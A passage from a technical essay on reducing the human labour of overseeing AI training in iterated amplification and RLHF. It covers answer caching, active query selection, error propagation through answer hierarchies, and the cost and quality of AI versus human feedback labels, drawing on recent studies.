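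In Elkins's two examples, pattern matching removed the need for further human decisions, but the computer still had to carry out every step of every evaluation.

| What the system reuses | Effect on human decisions | Effect on computing |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers to identical questions | H handles each distinct question once | Skips the whole branch below a repeated question |
| Stored decisions that fit a pattern | H demonstrates each pattern once | The system still works through every branch |
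| Context encodings | None | About ten times faster training in 2018 |
| A distilled model, X | H fills only the top position in each tree | One step per question, once X is trained |

When H' makes most of the decisions, too, stored answers mainly save computing time. H answers only the sample of questions that H' learns from, so memoization can save H only the repeats within that sample. If 5% of the sampled questions are repeats, H saves at most about 5% of the work. It would be worth having H answer some repeats anyway, because they show how consistently H answers.

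### Hit rates in answer caches

Ought also suggested training a model to recognize when two differently worded questions mean the same thing. Many developers now do something similar with semantic caches to reduce the cost of running language models. A semantic cache stores a model's past answers and represents each question as an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the question's meaning. If a new question's embedding is close enough to an old one's, the cache returns the old answer, which is called a hit.

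The possible saving depends on how often people ask the same things. Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, cite earlier studies in which about 33% of web searches and chatbot requests repeated or resembled earlier ones. Other sets of questions have far fewer repeats. *KGCache* (2026) tested a cache of retrieved facts on two such sets. Exact matching found no hits because no question appeared twice, and similarity matching found hits for at most 8.2% of questions.

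Chakraborty, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses*, compared exact, similarity and pattern matching for extracting the item and the highest acceptable price from 10,000 shopping requests. No request appeared twice, so returning an old answer unchanged was always a mistake. Their own system, GenCache, uses pattern matching. A language model looks at several similar requests and writes a short program to extract the right details from new ones.

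| Matching method | Hits, fixed wording | Share of those hits that were wrong | Hits, varied wording | Share of those hits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | No hits | 0% | No hits |
| Similarity | 91% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Pattern (GenCache) | 98% | 2% | 84% | 8% |

GenCache did much better, but its patterns could pick out the wrong words. Given "want a wireless headphone. need it in black", one program identified "it in black" as the item the customer wanted to buy.

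The researchers also tried GenCache in an AI agent that diagnoses faults in Microsoft's cloud services. Exact matching alone handled 34% of the agent's requests, and adding patterns raised this to 55%. The agent's work is unusually repetitive, since one type of fault accounted for 69% of the 298 incidents. In three incidents, a reused answer sent the agent to the wrong troubleshooting document. For a shopping agent, adding patterns raised the share of requests handled from 6% to 37%.

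Similarity matching often confuses questions that look alike but need different answers. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, give the example of asking how to pause a subscription and how to cancel one. In their tests on about 210,000 requests, a loose similarity threshold led to wrong answers for 11–34% of all requests, though a human check of the data suggested the true rates were somewhat lower.

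Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, found an even larger problem with a very loose threshold. Their caches had hit rates of 51–60% on chatbot requests and questions from the website Quora. The rates fell to 1.1–2.2% when they counted only the hits where a language model judged that a correct answer to the old question would also fully answer the new one.

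A stricter threshold wouldn't have solved this for the chatbot requests. Even among the closest tenth of matches, only 8.9% were suitable, because many long requests shared a template and differed only in the part that mattered. Transit questions could have the same problem if they all began with the same long description of the city and ended with different requests.

Developers can also have another model check doubtful matches before the cache returns an answer. Xin and Abouelseoud found that a perfect checker would raise the share of requests a cache could answer by 20 to 28 percentage points at the same error rate. An off-the-shelf model raised it by only 0.9 to 3.1 points on one dataset and made results worse on another. A checker trained on labeled matches from the same dataset beat similarity alone in all 18 comparisons. It still worked when about 30% of the labels were wrong.

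In amplification, H would have to provide some of those labels, which uses up part of the human time that the cache saves. But deciding whether an old answer fits a new question should be quicker than answering the question from scratch.

### Stored answers that go stale

In iterated amplification, an answer can also become outdated because X has improved. Early in training, when X can't yet handle 8 applications of a shuffle, H returns a question mark for 16 applications. A permanent store of answers would keep returning that question mark even after X had learned to handle 8, so H would also fail on 32. The 2018 system avoided this by discarding each answer after about ten uses.

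After each round, it would make sense for developers to discard only the stored answers that depend on X's subanswers, such as cost estimates. If they cleared the whole store, H would have to repeat value judgments that were still good.

Ought's taxonomy describes a more selective approach, in which workspaces stay open after someone has replied. If a reply later changes, the system marks as stale the workspace that used it, and a person revises it. If the revision changes that workspace's reply, the system marks the workspace one level up as stale too. A correction six levels below the top question could therefore require six human revisions, or more if other branches share the same answer.

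Answers also become outdated when the world changes, for example when interest rates move or cities open new transit lines. Xin and Abouelseoud saw a related problem in several years of customer-support messages on Twitter. The share of correct matches drifted over time, and training the checker on old labels made results worse. A simple statistical test could detect the change, but it needed a supply of new labels.

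### Similar questions in different contexts

The more context the system compares, the less often two questions match. For example, Ought considered giving each workspace a budget that limits how much work it can request. Two otherwise identical workspaces with different budgets would no longer match, and Ought expected this to reduce the number of matches substantially. It suggested rounding budgets to the nearest power of ten, hiding them behind pointers, or using a trained model that can ignore small differences.

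If a subquestion includes too little context, H can reuse an answer where it doesn't apply. The two searches for comparable transit projects look like the same question, but the best comparison might be a city with similar soil for construction costs and a city with similar trains for maintenance costs. If H reused the construction answer for maintenance, the maintenance estimate could be badly off.

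Pointers don't completely solve this problem, because H has to decide which ones to open. If H compares the costs of #1 and #2 without opening them, H will ask the same subquestions about a tunnel as about a bus lane. The system will then ask those same subquestions about every later pair of designs.

Real people also aren't pure functions, and they often disagree with each other, as the RLHF labelers did. If H is several people, a table keeps whichever answer came first, even if most of the others would have disagreed. A model trained on many people's answers will usually learn something closer to the common view.

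### One wrong entry, many wrong answers

Reuse also spreads mistakes. Suppose the system stores a wrong answer for where one item ends up after two applications of a shuffle. If the item takes many applications to return to its starting place, that answer affects 2 of the stored answers for 4 applications, 4 of those for 8, 8 of those for 16 and 16 of those for 32. Counting the original, one mistake therefore normally makes 31 of the 320 answers wrong. Without storage, the system would work out each of the 320 answers separately, so a single mistaken split would make only one wrong.

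Wrong hits add up in a similar way. If 2% of hits are wrong, as with GenCache on requests with fixed wording, an answer that depends on 31 independent hits has a 47% chance of using at least one wrong hit. If 8% are wrong, the chance is 92%.

However, a stored mistake is easier to repair than one that X has learned. Once someone notices it, the system can correct the stored answer and redo the answers that depend on it. Fixing a learned mistake requires training X on better answers, because X has no single entry to correct.

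Chakraborty and colleagues tested a version of GenCache that deleted a program whenever another AI model judged its output wrong. With fixed wording, the share of wrong hits fell from 2% to 0.4%, but the hit rate fell from 98% to 82%. That judge could compare each output with a known correct answer. The transit question doesn't have one, so H would have to do at least some of the checking. It would make sense to start with the stored answers that the largest number of other answers depend on.

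## Choosing which questions to put to the human

Even when no question repeats, some of H's answers improve H' much more than others. If H' already predicts that H will ask about total cost next, watching H do so adds almost nothing. Active query selection means sending H the cases whose labels developers expect to improve H' most. The idea is older than RLHF. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) traces its basic form, uncertainty sampling, to 1994. In uncertainty sampling, the learner selects the cases where it is least confident of its prediction.

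### What one comparison teaches

Comparisons are the easiest case to work out. RLHF's formula for predicting choices, called the Bradley-Terry model, depends only on the difference d between two scores. The chance that H prefers the first of two transit assessments is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Developers want to learn d from H's choice. Let y be 1 if H picks the first assessment and 0 if H picks the second. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a value of d fits H's choice, is

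y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

When d changes, p changes at the rate p(1 − p), so the slope of the log-likelihood is

y(1 − p) − (1 − y)p = y − p.

This slope is how hard the answer pushes the estimate of d up or down. If p is 0.95 and H makes the expected choice, the push is only 0.05. In the 5% of cases where H makes the other choice, it is −0.95. The average squared push is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation teaches about an unknown number:

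p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95, so a comparison that could go either way gives about five times as much information as one with a nearly certain outcome. After n comparisons, the typical error in d is about 1/√(np(1 − p)). Reducing it to 0.2 takes 100 comparisons at p = 0.5 and about 526 at p = 0.95. At two minutes per comparison, that is about 3.3 hours and 17.5 hours, respectively.

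A reward model has to learn what makes outputs good in general, as well as the difference between two particular ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a formula for the information in one comparison when the model's score is a weighted sum of an output's features. The information is p(1 − p)xxᵀ, where p is the probability that H prefers the first output and x lists how the two outputs differ on each feature. A useful comparison therefore needs an uncertain outcome and two outputs that differ a lot. If two assessments differ by one comma, p is about 0.5 but x is close to zero, so H's choice between them gives almost no information.

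### Telling ignorance from a real tie

Developers don't know p, so they use a model's estimate of it. That estimate can be close to 0.5 either because the model hasn't learned what H thinks or because H has no preference. Uncertainty sampling doesn't distinguish between the two cases, so in the 2018 shortest-path puzzle, for example, it would have kept selecting questions about the one choice that H makes at random.

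One way to separate the two is to train an ensemble, a group of models that learn from the same labels but start from different random settings. If the models disagree, at least some of them have something to learn. Expected information measures this disagreement using entropy, which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0.47 bits for a 90% chance. It is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions.

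| Predicted chance that H prefers the first output | Uncertainty, p(1 − p) | Disagreement (variance) | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% from every model | 0.25 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 10% from half the models, 90% from the other half | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| 95% from every model | 0.05 | 0 | 0 bits |

Asghari and colleagues used disagreement within an ensemble to choose questions in the experiments that matched the results of 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. The ensemble consisted of 100 small networks attached to one shared model, and they added less than 5% to its size. For each prompt, the language model wrote 16 responses, and the system chose the pair on which the ensemble's predictions varied most. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The ensemble disagreed least on the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most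 on "positive" and "Neutral."

Some uncertainty isn't worth resolving because it doesn't affect the decision. For example, H may find it hard to rank two terrible transit designs, but the city will build neither. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, therefore aim queries at the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy.

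If several people answer at once, developers also have to choose questions in batches, and the hundred questions that are most informative individually may all be about the same thing. Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, addresses this by scoring the batch as a whole. Suppose H's answers so far carry one unit of information about how much cost matters and one about how much delay matters. A common rule maximizes the product of the two. A batch that added two units about cost would score 3 × 1 = 3, while a batch that added one unit about each would score 2 × 2 = 4. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of design to choose which pairs of attempts people should compare. They prove limits on how far the resulting policy can fall short, but leave tests with real people to later work.

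Since H's time is the limit, the best measure is information per minute. Close calls probably take people longer than obvious choices. If a close call takes three times as long, its information advantage over an obvious choice falls from about 5.3 times per label to about 1.8 times per minute.

*QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) applies this idea to choosing the type of question as well. Besides picking the better of two options, a person can adjust one feature until the options are equally good. For example, H might state how much extra delay would cancel out a transit design's lower cost. Burnat cites a study of 83 roofing professionals in which such adjustments took only about 15% more time and effort than simple choices, so an adjustment is worth requesting when it provides over 15% more information. With simulated decision-makers, Burnat's system asked for adjustments in about 20% of its queries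 on an easy optimization problem and 35% on a hard one.

Other methods choose whom to ask. A common model gives each person a consistency β and replaces d with βd in the formula for p. The information about d then becomes β²p(1 − p), so on a close call, an answer from a person with β = 2 gives four times as much information as one from a person with β = 1. Erskine and colleagues estimated the reliability of several simulated trainers during training and asked them about the actions with the most uncertain value. The learning systems improved faster on most tasks.

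Asking labelers less often because they seem inconsistent with their colleagues is risky when people's judgments define the goal. A labeler who always checks wheelchair access would look inconsistent next to colleagues who ignore it. The system would then ask that labeler less often and learn even less about wheelchair access.

### Savings measured with simulated people

Most recent tests of active selection use a program or an AI model in place of the person. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) found a large saving in a fully simulated experiment, reported in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*. They gave 100 items hidden scores and tried to recover the scores from noisy comparisons. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, borrows from chess tournaments. It starts with random pairs, updates every item's rating after each round, and then picks the pairs with the highest p(1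 − p) for the next round, where p is the predicted probability that one item beats the other.

Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs with a Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500 to do better, which would make the saving about 86%. But the researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry model with only 20 small optimization steps, so some of the gap may come from a poor fit. The paper is also inconsistent about the budget, since another part says Swiss InfoGain used around 550 comparisons.

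100 items form only 4,950 pairs, so 17,500 random comparisons cover each pair three or four times on average. A reward model never gets such dense coverage, because it has to score outputs that nobody has compared. Swiss InfoGain also needs each round's results before it can choose the next pairs, while developers can prepare random pairs in advance.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) tested selection on a small language model in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*. They estimated uncertainty from a single reward model because training an ensemble of large models takes a lot of compute. They measured how sharply the model's error rose when they changed the roughly 512 parameters of its last layer. If a parameter can change a lot without making the predictions worse, the labels haven't yet determined its value.

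For each prompt, the system picked a response that seemed good and then a rival to compare it with. The rival could be another strong response, the one that made the outcome of the comparison most uncertain, or a compromise between these two criteria. Another reward model, PairRM, judged the comparisons in place of people.

| Comparisons | Best selection setting | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (average of three runs) | 59.7% | 56.1% |
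| 3,500 (one run) | 63.5% | 54.9% |

The percentages are the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. Selection did better than random choice at both sizes, but the random version got slightly worse with more labels. This suggests that the results are noisy, so we can't reliably estimate from them how many labels selection saved. The best result with 3,500 comparisons came from always choosing a strong rival and ignoring uncertainty. Going purely by uncertainty reached 58.7%.

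In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) look for pairs of responses with a large predicted difference in quality. They collected responses from 30 language models, and a large language model judged one pair for each prompt. Their two selection methods consistently did better than random selection and methods that looked for uncertainty. With as few as one-sixth of the labels, the resulting data trained models as well as or better than earlier datasets did.

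This doesn't contradict the p = 0.5 rule, which measures how much a label reveals about the difference between two scores. A model that trains directly on pairs may learn more from a clear example of a good response next to a bad one. People also make more labeling mistakes on close calls. One method, DeltaUCB, still allows for uncertainty by choosing the pair whose difference in quality could plausibly be largest, even if another pair has a larger estimated difference.

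### When random choice does as well

Selecting questions can also fail to improve performance, or make it worse. In the 2017 robot and Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues asked people about the clips on which the predictions of an ensemble of reward models differed most. They called the method crude and, as Cercola and colleagues point out, found that it hurt performance on some tasks.

A broader test nine years later had a similar outcome. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained four language models with up to 7 billion parameters using direct preference optimization, collecting new comparisons from AI judges as the models changed. One version chose pairs of responses at random. The other chose the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs that the model rated furthest apart.

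Selection gave no consistent improvement, whether the judge was a small reward model or one of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Each cycle of selection and training also took about 20 times as long. The extra time would matter less with human judges, who might need an hour for each transit comparison.

Active selection did prevent some failures. Gemma-2B, the model most prone to collapse, lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on general ability tests after random selection with one of the judges. Results varied widely between runs, and some runs collapsed completely. With active selection, the model kept its abilities. The effect was much smaller for the stronger models.

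Oh and colleagues think random pairs do well because a modern model's own responses already make informative comparisons. Asghari and colleagues also found that fresh responses alone helped a lot, but adding selection helped further. The results could differ because Asghari and colleagues trained a separate reward model with an ensemble to measure uncertainty, while Oh and colleagues used neither and tested only one selection rule. Both groups used AI judges, so it is unclear which result would hold for people.

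### Confident errors

Choosing questions by uncertainty or disagreement fails when every model confidently gives the same wrong answer, because the question never goes to H for correction. For example, every copy of H' might have learned to predict that H's next subquestion is about cost when H would have asked about wheelchair access.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems, using each model's own most common answer as the label where they had no correct one. Performance rose at first and then collapsed. Training reinforced wrong majority answers, which made the next round of majority answers less accurate.

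A wrong label does more harm when the correct answer is among the model's other answers. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times, giving 12 five times and 15 three times. The training method rewards answers that match the label, then subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the label is the majority answer, 12, each 12 gets +0.77 and each 15 gets −1.29. If 15 is correct, each 12 should get −0.77 and each 15 should get +1.29, so the majority label trains the model in exactly the wrong direction. If neither answer is correct, all eight should get zero, which is closer to the scores the majority label gives.

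Wang and colleagues measure this harm as the distance between the two lists of numbers, which is 5.7 in the first case and 2.8 in the second. They can't calculate it without the correct answer, so they train two small classifiers to predict it. The first picks out problems where the majority answer is probably right, and the model trains on those answers. The second estimates where a correct label would help most among the remaining problems. The system requests labels for those problems and discards the rest.

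The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Correct labels used | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, chosen by uncertainty | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20%, chosen by the classifiers | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

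Labeling 20% of the problems, chosen at random or by uncertainty, was no better than labeling none, because the model still trained on the other 80%, including problems with wrong majority answers. Both methods did better when the researchers dropped the unlabeled problems. Part of the classifiers' advantage therefore comes from discarding bad labels. The choice of which problems to label also mattered, since results got worse when the researchers replaced the second classifier with a random choice. All the correct labels came from an existing dataset.

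Lightman and colleagues used known answers to look for confident errors in 2023. In an experiment related to PRM800K, their set of step-level labels, they had a small reward model score many solutions to each problem. They mostly selected solutions that scored highly but reached the wrong final answer, because the reward model had missed a mistake in those. They estimated that this made each label worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. A larger reward model supplied the labels in this experiment, although people labeled PRM800K itself. Developers can't find confident errors this way for the transit question, because it has no known answer.

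Christiano's *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* proposes using disagreement in a setting where it does offer some protection. Developers have several models that predict H's answers. One is good, the others may be as bad as possible, and nobody knows which is which. The system asks H about questions on which the models disagree.

If the good model is always right, each question the models disagree on exposes at least one bad model once the human answers it, so 20 models would need at most 19 questions. Whenever all the remaining models agree, their answer must be correct. This requires at least one good model, and an ensemble trained on the same labels might have none, because every model could make the same mistake.

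Developers can reduce this risk by choosing some queries at random, so that any question can reach H, however confident the models are. Suppose H has time for 1,000 queries and 200 of them are random. If the models are confidently wrong about 2% of all questions, the random queries will include four of those errors on average, and the chance of missing them all is less than 2%. Much rarer errors would still get through.

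The random queries also show whether selection is working. A selection rule picks hard cases, so the error rate on those cases is a poor estimate of the overall error rate. Once a random query reveals a confident error, such as the missing question about wheelchair access, developers can have H spend more time on similar cases.

### Errors that grow on the way up

Choosing queries is harder in amplification because answers depend on other answers. When X is uncertain about a question, H answers it with help from more copies of X, which may also be uncertain. Christiano called the problem of making this work reliably "robust hierarchical active learning" in ALBA, an early version of his scheme.

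The number of requests to H can grow quickly with depth. Suppose H uses ten subanswers for each question and X is unsure of 20% of them. One request to H then leads to two at the next level, then four, then eight, for a total of 15. If X is unsure of only 5%, each request leads to half a request on average, and the total stays below two at any depth. X therefore has to be confident about most subquestions, so its confident errors matter more.

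Even rare errors at the bottom level can ruin the answers at the top. Suppose 0.1% of bottom-level answers are bad, each higher answer uses ten from the level below, and one bad input makes an answer bad. Then 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, of answers at the next level are bad. One level higher it is about 10%, and at the level above that, where each answer depends on 1,000 bottom-level answers, it is 63%. Someone who checked 100 random bottom-level answers would have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong.

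This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that H never notices them. If H caught nine out of ten bad inputs, the share of bad answers would stay at about 0.1% at every level. Taking the majority answer from several copies of X would also remove many random mistakes. If three copies each have an independent 0.1% chance of error, at least two are wrong only about three times in a million. But voting doesn't help with questions that every copy gets wrong.

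Higher levels may also encounter bad inputs more often than chance would suggest. Suppose X estimates the costs of 1,000 transit designs and recommends the cheapest. If each estimate has an independent 0.1% chance of being far too low, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. In that case, X will probably recommend a design whose cost it has badly underestimated, even if most of its estimates are good.

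For this reason, the proposed solution searches for harmful inputs from the top down. In the transit example, the search would start with questions where a bad answer would do serious damage, such as which design the city should build. After finding a bad answer, it would look for the subanswer responsible, then for the input that made that subanswer bad, and so on down to a question small enough for H to judge alone. H's label on that question would help train the bottom level, which would in turn improve the answers at the levels above.

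Searching from the top can save a lot of checking. In the example with ten inputs per answer, finding a bad answer with 95% probability takes about 3,000 random checks at the bottom level but only about 30 two levels higher. Tracing a bad answer from there to the bottom means examining at most 20 subanswers. Even if each of the 30 checks took an hour, they would take less time than 3,000 one-minute checks. Searching from the top would also focus the checking on errors that affect important answers.

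The search can't guarantee that no harmful inputs remain, but it can aim to make them so hard to find that X is unlikely to come across one, even when X is looking for the best-scoring option. For that, the searcher would have to be at least as good as X at finding bad inputs, and H, with X's help, would have to recognize a bad answer at the top, where the questions are hardest to judge. If a transit assessment is persuasive and every copy of X makes the same mistake about it, the search might never start.

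## What AI feedback costs and how good it is

With AI feedback, a language model follows written instructions to answer the questions developers choose. Developers don't train it on a particular person's decisions, as they do with the overseer model H', so they can start without any human examples. Each label costs a cent or two, and its value depends largely on whether the model makes mistakes that a person would have avoided.

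### How a model labels a pair of answers

A developer gives the model a task, some criteria and two answers, and asks which answer is better. In a customer-service example from *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the criteria require a response to be courteous, clear and concise, and to address the customer's concern directly. Developers can also rank the criteria by importance. In *RLTHF* (2025), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues listed six qualities of a good summary, from capturing the essence of the text to style. They told the model to give more weight to the qualities near the top of the list and to write a short reason before choosing.

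Language models sometimes favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Developers therefore show the two answers in both orders, usually several times, and take a majority vote. Suppose a model compares transit assessments A and B 32 times, half of them with A first. If it picks A 14 times out of 16 when A comes first and 8 times when A comes second, A wins 22 to 10. If it picks A 14 times when A comes first but only twice when A comes second, the result is a tie, and the model was mostly responding to the order.

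In their study of human and AI-made training data, Banerjee and colleagues used 32 votes in random order for each pair and discarded the ties. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combined several votes from each model, then combined the results of different models, so that one model's bias would matter less.

As with several copies of X, voting doesn't correct a mistake that every vote shares. Most of the votes may also be unnecessary. In Banerjee and colleagues' data, the average vote matched the majority 92% of the time for chatbot replies and 88% for summaries, so one vote would usually have produced the same label as 32.

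Training on AI feedback dates from the early 2020s. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues replaced human preference labels with an AI model's judgments, based on rules that people had written. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared models trained by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and from human feedback (RLHF), using equal numbers of labeled examples. But a developer with a fixed budget can afford many more AI labels than human ones, so an equal number isn't the most useful comparison.

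### The price of a label

Voting by AI judges accounted for about 99% of the cost of Banerjee and colleagues' AI-made examples. For their helpfulness dataset, generating the text cost about $16 and judging it cost $1,053, which comes to 1.02 cents for each of about 105,000 finished examples. Their summarization examples cost 1.94 cents each. These figures use commercial prices for small open models, and larger judges would cost more.

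The price of a human judgment varies much more, because it depends on how long the judgment takes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) paid raters $15 for a session of about an hour. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, people checked about 25 sentences an hour for factual errors. At $15 an hour, each check would cost about 60 cents.

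| Label | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| One vote by an AI judge | 0.03 to 0.06 cents |
| AI-made example, including 32 votes | 1 to 2 cents |
| Human choice between two Atari clips in 2017, at the US minimum wage | 0.7 cents |
| Human fact-check of one sentence | 60 cents |
| Human preference example, as estimated by Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 |
| H's four decisions on a transit question, at one minute each and $60 an hour | $4 |

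People were cheaper than this AI judge on the Atari clips, which took them only a few seconds each to judge. The AI judge costs far less for anything that requires reading.

AI labels also change the break-even calculation. If an attempt by X and an AI label each cost one cent, labeling every attempt only doubles the total cost. For the same money, H could judge only one attempt in 400 at $4 per question. Since developers using AI labels can afford to have every attempt judged, the quality of the labels matters more.

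### The same money spent on people or on AI

Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) to compare human and AI-made data at equal cost. The human data came from existing datasets. For the AI-made data, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote both sides of conversations, ending each with two alternative replies, and Reddit-style posts with two summaries each. Qwen-3-32B chose the better reply or summary.

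The researchers first trained the models to imitate the preferred answers, then trained them on the pairs with direct preference optimization. A third AI model, gpt-oss-20b, then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts. The researchers ran every combination of model, data and budget twice.

| Budget | Human examples | AI-made helpfulness examples | AI-made summarization examples |
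|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | About 9,800 | About 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | About 39,000 | About 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | About 98,000 | About 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

At an equal budget, models trained on human data never did better than models trained on AI-made data. With AI-made data, the models made most of their progress within the first few hundred dollars and then leveled off or got worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% at $1,000, while the share of its replies that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The researchers suspect that models soon have little new to learn from data made with one small generator and one judge.

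Human data became competitive only at $13,000. At that budget, HelpSteer3, the best of the human helpfulness datasets, beat the best AI-made result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarization, human data remained behind AI-made data for all three models. Llama, for example, reached 59% with human data and 72% with AI-made data.

The researchers also tried mixtures with a total budget of $13,000, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. At 99%, the human share buys 9,900 examples, and the remaining 1% buys about 12,700 AI-made examples for helpfulness or about 6,700 for summarization. In nearly every case, the mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. On summarization, Llama's win rate was between 52% and 56% with every mixture, lower than with either source alone.

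### Problems with the comparison

An AI judge scored all of these results, and it might favor the same kinds of answers as the AI model that labeled the training data. To check the judge, two of the researchers labeled 50 test comparisons for each task. The researchers also compared the judge with a newer one on a much larger sample.

| Who is compared | Agreement on helpfulness | Agreement on summarization |
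|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% | 60% |
| First person and the AI judge | 72% | 78% |
| Second person and the AI judge | 76% | 66% |
| The AI judge and a newer AI judge | 84% | 66% |

The judge agreed with each person about as often as the two people agreed with each other. But with only 50 comparisons, the human figures have a margin of error of 11 to 14 percentage points. On summarization, the two people may have agreed no more often than chance, so matching their agreement rate is weak evidence that the judge is good. The sample is also too small to rule out a moderate bias toward AI-made data.

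The judge's instructions put format and brevity ahead of content, which may also have affected which summaries it preferred. Models trained on AI-made data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, while models trained on the human data averaged 213. Someone who cared more about missing details might have ranked the summaries differently.

The price of $1.30 per human example is an estimate from a single project in 2022, which paid people at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples, but the researchers got the same overall pattern with prices from $1.00 to $1.60. For $1,000 to buy the 10,000 examples that made a large difference, the price would have to fall to 10 cents. At $15 an hour, 10 cents pays for 24 seconds of work, which isn't enough to read two long replies carefully.

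A bigger problem is that the examples differed in their text as well as in their labels. The human summarization data contained summaries by Reddit users and language models from 2020, while a newer model wrote the AI-made summaries. Since each model began by imitating the preferred answers, better-written summaries could have improved the results even if the labels were no better. Having people and an AI judge label the same pairs would be a fairer test of the labels.

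Results also differed greatly among the human datasets, depending on the text and how people expressed their preferences. For example, SHP infers people's preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, and all three models did worse after training on it than with no training.

The study is good evidence that a project with a few hundred dollars should use AI-made data for ordinary chatbot replies and summaries. It doesn't show that an AI model's judgment can replace H's, because none of the tasks involved choosing subquestions and everything the judge needed fit in a single prompt.

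### Sending people only the difficult cases

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small amount of well-targeted human data might work better than their mixtures. In routing, an AI model labels the easy cases and people label the ones it would probably get wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues designed RLTHF to find those cases, in five steps:

1. A language model labels all the pairs.
2. A reward model trains on those labels.
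3. The system subtracts the reward model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the preferred one, and ranks the pairs by the difference.
4. It keeps the labels with the largest differences, reverses the most negative ones and sends people some of the doubtful pairs in between.
5. A new reward model trains on the corrected data, and the process repeats.

Suppose the language model labeled transit assessment A better than B, but the reward model gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 1.3. The difference is −0.8, so this label conflicts with what the reward model learned from the others and is a good candidate for a human check.

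With human labels on 6% of a dataset of chatbot conversations, accuracy rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o alone to 89.6%. With human labels on 7% of the Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Language models trained on the resulting data did slightly better than models trained on the full human-labeled datasets. The method repeats each human label several times in the training data and leaves out many doubtful AI labels. With both steps turned off, five rounds of human labels improved accuracy on the chatbot data by less than one percentage point.

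But these experiments reused existing human labels. The researchers had reversed 20% to 25% of them because a reward model trained on the full set disagreed with them. They did this to remove human mistakes, and it improved the models they trained, but it also made the "human" answers easier for another reward model to predict. With real people, who are less consistent, 6% or 7% might not be enough.

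The Google DeepMind study used real people. Its AI rater checked 1,918 sentences from chatbot responses by searching the web. The researchers ran the rater 50 times on each sentence, took the majority answer and used the share of runs that gave that answer as the rater's confidence. People took over for the 280 sentences (15%) where confidence was 62% or lower.

On those sentences, the AI rater was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Overall, combining the AI and human raters gave 89.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for people alone.

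People rated each of the 280 sentences 5.5 times on average, which took about 61 hours at the study's average pace. Rating all 1,918 would have taken about 420 hours. The 61 hours of work yielded only about 30 more correct answers than the AI rater gave, or about two hours per extra correct answer. At $15 an hour, each one cost about $30, much more than the price of a single label.

Two studies in 2026 tried routing on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covered science questions, long documents and attempts at deception. Only 8.9% of the items were ones that people got right and the AI model got wrong, and the system couldn't identify them. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence predicted whether its answer was correct no better than chance.

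Shi and colleagues then collected 35,613 human judgments on 3,957 safety-related items. People could add more here, since they were right where Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items. Perfect routing between the two would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tested 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and sources. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below always using whichever source was better overall.

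| Study | Share labeled by people | AI alone | AI and people |
|---|---|---|---|
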